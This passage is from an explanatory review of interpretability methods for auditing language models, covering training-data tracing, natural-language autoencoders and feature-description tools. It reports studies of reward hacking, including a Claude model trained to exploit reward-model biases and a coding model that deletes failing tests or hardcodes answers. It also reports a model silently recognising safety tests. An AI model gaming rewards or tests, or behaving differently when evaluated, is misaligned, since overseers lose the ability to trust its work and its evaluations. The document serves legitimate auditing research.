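Murray and colleagues looked for the causes of such behavior in Tülu 3, a model whose training data is public. Tülu 3 sometimes wrote computer code in response to formally worded prompts that didn't ask for any. The word "elucidate" occurred about 2,000 times in the training data, 85% of them in a single coding dataset. Their tracing method identified "highly formal and elaborate vocabulary" as the trigger. That description may be at the right level of abstraction, but the correlation alone doesn't show whether the model responds to formal language in general or to a few words like "elucidate".

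In another test, about 250 training examples taught the model to reject false claims about inventions, such as the one implied by asking when James Watt invented the airplane. The trained model also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod. Removing some of the training examples, or adding examples with true claims, made this mistake less common. The description "rejects false claims about inventions" would have fit the training examples perfectly, but it was too narrow for what the model had learned.

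The categories that Rahn and colleagues found may come from the training data, but nobody has yet traced them to particular datasets.

### Single edits and whole categories

Changing one part of a prompt and keeping the rest the same can show that the change affected the model's response to that prompt, but not how many other prompts it would affect in the same way. In one CHIVE investigation, Gemma was asked to write an introduction to a story headlined "Gilligans Island Star Gave The Crew More Than Expected", and it invented a tale about secret donations to charity. Changing "Crew" to "Fans" stopped this. The investigation attributed the behavior to the mention of a concrete group of recipients, but the result fits the narrower explanation "mentions a crew" just as well. Trying "neighbors" or "nurses" would help distinguish the two explanations.

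Testing many prompts from a category shows how often a behavior occurs, but not which attribute is responsible. Even replacing a single attribute may not isolate its effect, because the language model writes new prompts for the new category. Prompts in Polish might also be shorter or more polite than those in Russian.

Making the same edit to many prompts combines the advantages of both. Murray and colleagues noticed that one of Tülu 3's math datasets often paired LaTeX, a language for typesetting formulas, with answers that called a Python tool. Tülu 3 can't access that tool, so it can only make up the results. Adding LaTeX to ordinary math problems, without changing their meaning, made the model call the tool 50% more often and lowered its accuracy.

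In a similar experiment, they rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of another training dataset, whose answers were mostly short. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average, and its accuracy fell by 14%. The same rewriting barely affected Qwen2-7B, a model with different training, so the new style had not simply made the questions harder.

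## Reports from model audits and from people who read descriptions

Editing a prompt works best when an investigator already suspects what to change. Auditors who examine a new model before its release often start with a strange transcript and no good guess about its cause, and some read descriptions of the model's activations to form one. They have no known correct answer to check these descriptions against, so the evidence about which ones to trust comes from spot checks, follow-up experiments and later findings.

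### How a natural-language autoencoder works

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a tool that Anthropic uses in these audits. It consists of two language models, both adapted from the model under study:

1. The verbalizer receives an activation h, the list of numbers that the model computed at one token, and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
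2. The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. Its attempt is ĥ.

Training adjusts both to reduce the squared difference ‖h − ĥ‖². The usual measure of success is

share of variance explained = 1 − (average ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

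This formula doesn't require the paragraphs to be true or even readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of texts and penalized the verbalizer for departing too far from the style of those summaries.

Recall doesn't apply to the verbalizer's paragraphs because each describes a single activation, whereas a label such as "pets" is a claim about every input that activates a unit. The paragraphs' level of abstraction matters because the same paragraph mixes broad claims with very specific ones.

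### Themes, names and details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary texts to find out which claims in its descriptions are reliable. Claude Haiku 4.5 split the descriptions into separate claims and checked each against the text. The examples below come from a text about Korean historical records. The percentages cover all the texts and are Anthropic's figures, as reported in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026).

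| Level | Example | Claims that were true of the text |
|---|---|---|
| theme | concerns historical records of the Joseon dynasty | 64% |
| named entity | mentions a historical figure named Jungjong | 28% |
| detail | an alleged quotation | 24% |

False claims were usually close to the subject of the text. One description named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the official annals of Korea's Joseon dynasty, though the text didn't mention them. An auditor who took this to mean "something about Korean court records" would have been right.

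Broad claims are easier to get right, though. Any text that quotes the annals of the Joseon dynasty also concerns Joseon records, so the broader claim is true at least as often. "The text is in English" would be true even more often. The 64% is a reason to trust themes more than details, but not a reason to think that the theme is what mattered to the model.

Claims about the last token of a text were more likely to be true if they had also appeared in the descriptions of the nine tokens before it. This may partly reflect the same advantage, since neighboring words usually share a theme but not a detail.

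The reconstructor provides a third check. Deleting a true claim from a description worsened the rebuilt activation more, on average, than deleting a false one, and deleting a false but related claim worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. These differences were noisy, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider the reconstructor only a weak test of any single claim.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, replaced specific claims with false alternatives instead of deleting them. This made the reconstruction noticeably worse for only 1.6% to 4.2% of 1,517 claims about activations of Qwen 2.5 7B, depending on the cut-off. The test misses a lot, since a control version recovered a known topic from the activation only 28% of the time. But even if the true share were several times higher, the reconstruction wouldn't depend on most of the specific claims. Paraphrasing a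 description did little harm, while masking its content words ruined the reconstruction, so the reconstruction depended on the description's general meaning.

Comparing a description with randomly chosen ones hides this weakness, just as random negatives hide an overly broad label. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the true description of an activation ranked above descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It ranked above fluent rewrites of itself with one, two or four false claims only 56% to 64% of the time.

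### Why training doesn't remove false details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat with more training, even though false claims contribute less to the reconstruction. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on three open models and found that false and unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. The source text contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of the claims in descriptions from four autoencoders that Anthropic had released. A judge who read only those descriptions could still pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

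Zhang and Turner started training an autoencoder on deliberately false summaries. After training, it explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a normal autoencoder. Only 0.7% of its claims were true, compared with 7.6% for the normal one. The model was small and had little training data, but the result shows that reconstruction can succeed with almost no true claims. One likely reason is that even the false summaries correctly quoted the final word of the text, which is the part of a description that matters most for rebuilding the activation.

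The training can also fail to reward a description for being more specific. Lek and colleagues give an example in which an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. A description that narrows this to "left or right" is informative. But left and right average to zero, and so do all four directions, so the reconstructor's best guess stays the same and the verbalizer gets no extra reward. Their alternative rewards descriptions for narrowing the range of possible activations. For Gemma 3 12B, it cut the share of false or unsupported claims from 78% to 61%, and the descriptions remained about as useful for classifying the texts.

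Penalizing false claims directly has the different side effect of making explanations vaguer, since the easiest way to make fewer mistakes is to claim less. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried this on Qwen3-8B. One test text announced a university's Korean language event, with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary autoencoder placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola Chicago. The one penalized throughout training called it an "academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation", which is right but much vaguer. A short penalty phase at the end of training made the claims more accurate with little of this vagueness.

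All these checks compare claims with the input text, so they can't verify claims about what the model is going to do, which are often the ones auditors care about. For example, the description of Opus 4.6's activation at the end of a poem's first line suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "carrots" to "cheese" and "habit" to "house" in the description, then steered the model with the difference between the two reconstructions. At sufficient strength, "mouse" and "house" became its most common rhymes. This supports the description as a whole, but since they changed all the related words together, it doesn't show which of them mattered.

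### The model that answered in Russian

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript, the user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian at tokens before the word "vodka" appeared, and suggested that the model had taken the user for a non-native speaker whose first language was "really" Russian. When the auditors replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

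The auditors then examined five transcripts, in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each, the descriptions mentioned the right language well before the model used it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. The auditors suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in the original language, and they later found such examples in the training data.

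The useful description was that the model guesses from slight cues that the user's first language isn't English. This covers all five transcripts and matches what the faulty examples would have taught the model. "Mentions vodka" would have been too narrow, as the edit showed. "Mixes up languages" would have been too broad, because it also covers switching to a language at random and gives no reason to look for translated prompts. The auditors had to compare transcripts to find the right level of abstraction, since the descriptions of any one transcript pointed to a single language.

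A case report like this can show that reading descriptions led auditors to a specific, checkable suspicion, but not how often that happens, because a success rate would also have to count unsuccessful leads. Finding the faulty examples doesn't prove that they caused the behavior, since proving that would require retraining the model without them. Auditors might also have guessed the cause from the transcripts alone.

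### A correlate that would pass the same tests

Anthropic also uses the descriptions to look for signs that a model has recognized a safety test without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked these signs and found that the descriptions mentioned testing more often in evaluations than in real use, and less often when the prompts were rewritten to be more realistic. Mentions also increased when the researchers steered the model towards the idea of being tested, and decreased when they steered it away.

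Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that these results show only that some internal state differs between tests and real use. A state representing "this prompt looks artificial" or "this is formatted like a benchmark" would differ in the same way. They argue more generally that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation without correctly explaining what the activation does.

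The steering result is harder to explain by formatting, because the steering direction came from comparing a prompt that announced a test with a matched prompt that didn't. But the direction could represent the topic of testing instead of a belief about the current conversation. An artificial-looking prompt from a real user would help distinguish between these descriptions.

### An audit with a known answer

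In one of Anthropic's comparisons, the correct answer was known in advance. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit biases that a fictional study attributed to reward models, which score a model's answers during training. One of these biases was a preference for recipes with chocolate. An AI agent had to find out why the trained model behaved strangely.

Agents with a natural-language autoencoder identified the root cause more often than agents without one, even when they couldn't search the training data. But they didn't find significantly more of the individual quirks. The autoencoder mainly helped them connect a quirk to the broader motive. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. They had features for single biases, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not for the general idea of exploiting a reward model.

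Both levels are correct, but they are useful for different predictions. A reader can use "adds chocolate to recipes" to predict what the model will do when someone asks for an omelette recipe. "Does what it thinks reward models prefer" also gives an auditor reason to look for biases that nobody has noticed. The level of the descriptions depended on the layer at which the autoencoder was trained. One trained just before the middle of the network produced terms related to reward models, while one trained at a later layer often produced descriptions of specific biases but not the general idea.

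### Whether descriptions reveal more than the text

The verbalizer in that audit began as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had already learned about the fictional study. It could have produced the idea from memory rather than from the activation. The description is still useful to an auditor, but it is weaker evidence about what the activation contained.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem in older methods. It calls information privileged if it is available from a model's internal states but not from ordinary use of the model. In the first test, a model answered questions, such as which currency a country uses, using either activations from another copy of itself or just the original text.

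| What the model received | Accuracy, Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy, Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| activations, after training to read them | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| activations, without such training | 0.38 | 0.27 |

The activations gave no overall advantage on these questions, so the questions can't show that a method reads anything beyond the text. Li and colleagues also trained a model to recover the input text from the activations. On many of the questions, answers based on the recovered text were about as good as those based on the activations.

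They then trained the target model, but not the verbalizer, on facts about invented people. In the version where the attributes were also invented, neither method answered any question correctly. When they instead trained only the verbalizer on the facts, its answers matched those facts 12% to 50% of the time, although the target model had never been trained on them.

*Activation Oracles* (2025) has since used harder tests for models that answer questions about activations, with tasks whose answers are not in the input text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) still reports that such tools can make false claims, give vague answers, and may simply be recovering the input text.

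The newest evidence suggests that the right level of abstraction depends on the reader. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age group, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's author. It did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the text for almost all of the 32 ways of asking, so the descriptions contained information that Qwen had picked up but couldn't report. But Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, did much better than Qwen did with either, so a stronger reader could find the clues in the text itself.

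They also found that more training and better autoencoders did little to reveal whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise, which would fit the CHIVE tests, where such tools failed to improve predictions. If so, an auditor may know that "Joseon records" is an accurate theme and still not know whether changing the theme would change the model's answer.

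### How analysts used descriptions

In the case study for *DECODE*, three researchers with interpretability experience diagnosed 16,384 sparse autoencoder features from Gemma 2 9B. Each worked alone for about two hours, labeled 138 to 168 features or pairs of features by hand, and let a classifier extend these judgments to the rest. For each feature, they could see descriptions from three explainers and examples that activated the feature. The software split the descriptions into phrases and grouped similar ones so the researchers could see where the explainers agreed.

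One analyst compared two features, one that fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", and another that fired only on "state". The first seemed to fire on every "sta" word except "state", a case of feature absorption. Each feature's description looked accurate on its own, and the exception became visible only when the analyst compared the two. The analyst saw only a few examples of each feature, so confirming the boundary would require testing new sentences with "state", "status" and "statement". Another analyst asked for a way to run such tests by typing in a text and seeing whether a feature fires.

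Agreement among explainers influenced what one analyst looked for. This analyst read the groups of phrases before the examples. For one feature, the explainers agreed on "missing", so the analyst searched the examples for that idea, found few matches and marked the description as inadequate. The analyst then looked more closely, saw that the examples expressed the idea in other words, such as "citation omitted", and changed the verdict. The same analyst reversed two other verdicts in this way. The two analysts who formed their own hypothesis first did not show this pattern. This is a reason to read the examples before the descriptions, though three people are too few to establish that the order matters.

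The case also shows that the level of a description depends partly on its reader. "Missing" was right if the reader took it to mean absence in general, but too narrow if the reader took it to mean something close to the word itself. Agreement between explainers does not show that the level is right, because explainers that learned from similar texts may tend to use the same everyday category.

The analysts judged 45% to 51% of the features to be well explained and attributed most failures to features with no coherent pattern. To check their labels, a *DECODE* author labeled 233 of the features with help from Claude Opus 4.8. The analysts recognized 67% to 87% of the incoherent features in this set, while a baseline using only automatic scores classified 58% of them as well explained. The analysts were much less consistent about whether a faulty description had missed a pattern in the wording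 or in the context. One found 70 features whose descriptions missed a pattern in the wording, and another found 1,187, mostly through the classifier. The study therefore provides better evidence that most failures involve incoherent features than it does about what the faulty descriptions missed.

### Turning a vague description into a rubric

Descriptions of whole-model behavior often begin with a word such as "cheating" or "rambling", which people recognize more easily than they define. Transluce's *Rubric Refinement*, a guide to the transcript-analysis tool Docent, describes a way to make such words precise:

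1. The user describes the behavior in ordinary language.
2. An AI agent reads a sample of transcripts and drafts a rubric, with a procedure for deciding whether a transcript matches.
3. The agent points out borderline cases and asks the user about them. The user can also label transcripts that the rubric gets wrong.
4. The agent revises the rubric until it fits what the user meant. A judge then applies it to the whole collection.

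Suppose an auditor wants to count how often a coding model cheats. One transcript shows the model deleting a failing test, another shows it writing code that works only for the tested inputs, and a third shows it copying a solution that someone left in the project folder. Whether the third counts as cheating depends on what the auditor wants to know, so the auditor can't settle it by collecting more data about the model. The answer affects both the count and which explanation of the behavior will look too narrow or too broad.

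The guide reports no measurements of how well the refined rubrics work. One way to check would be to have two people refine the same word separately and compare which transcripts their rubrics match.
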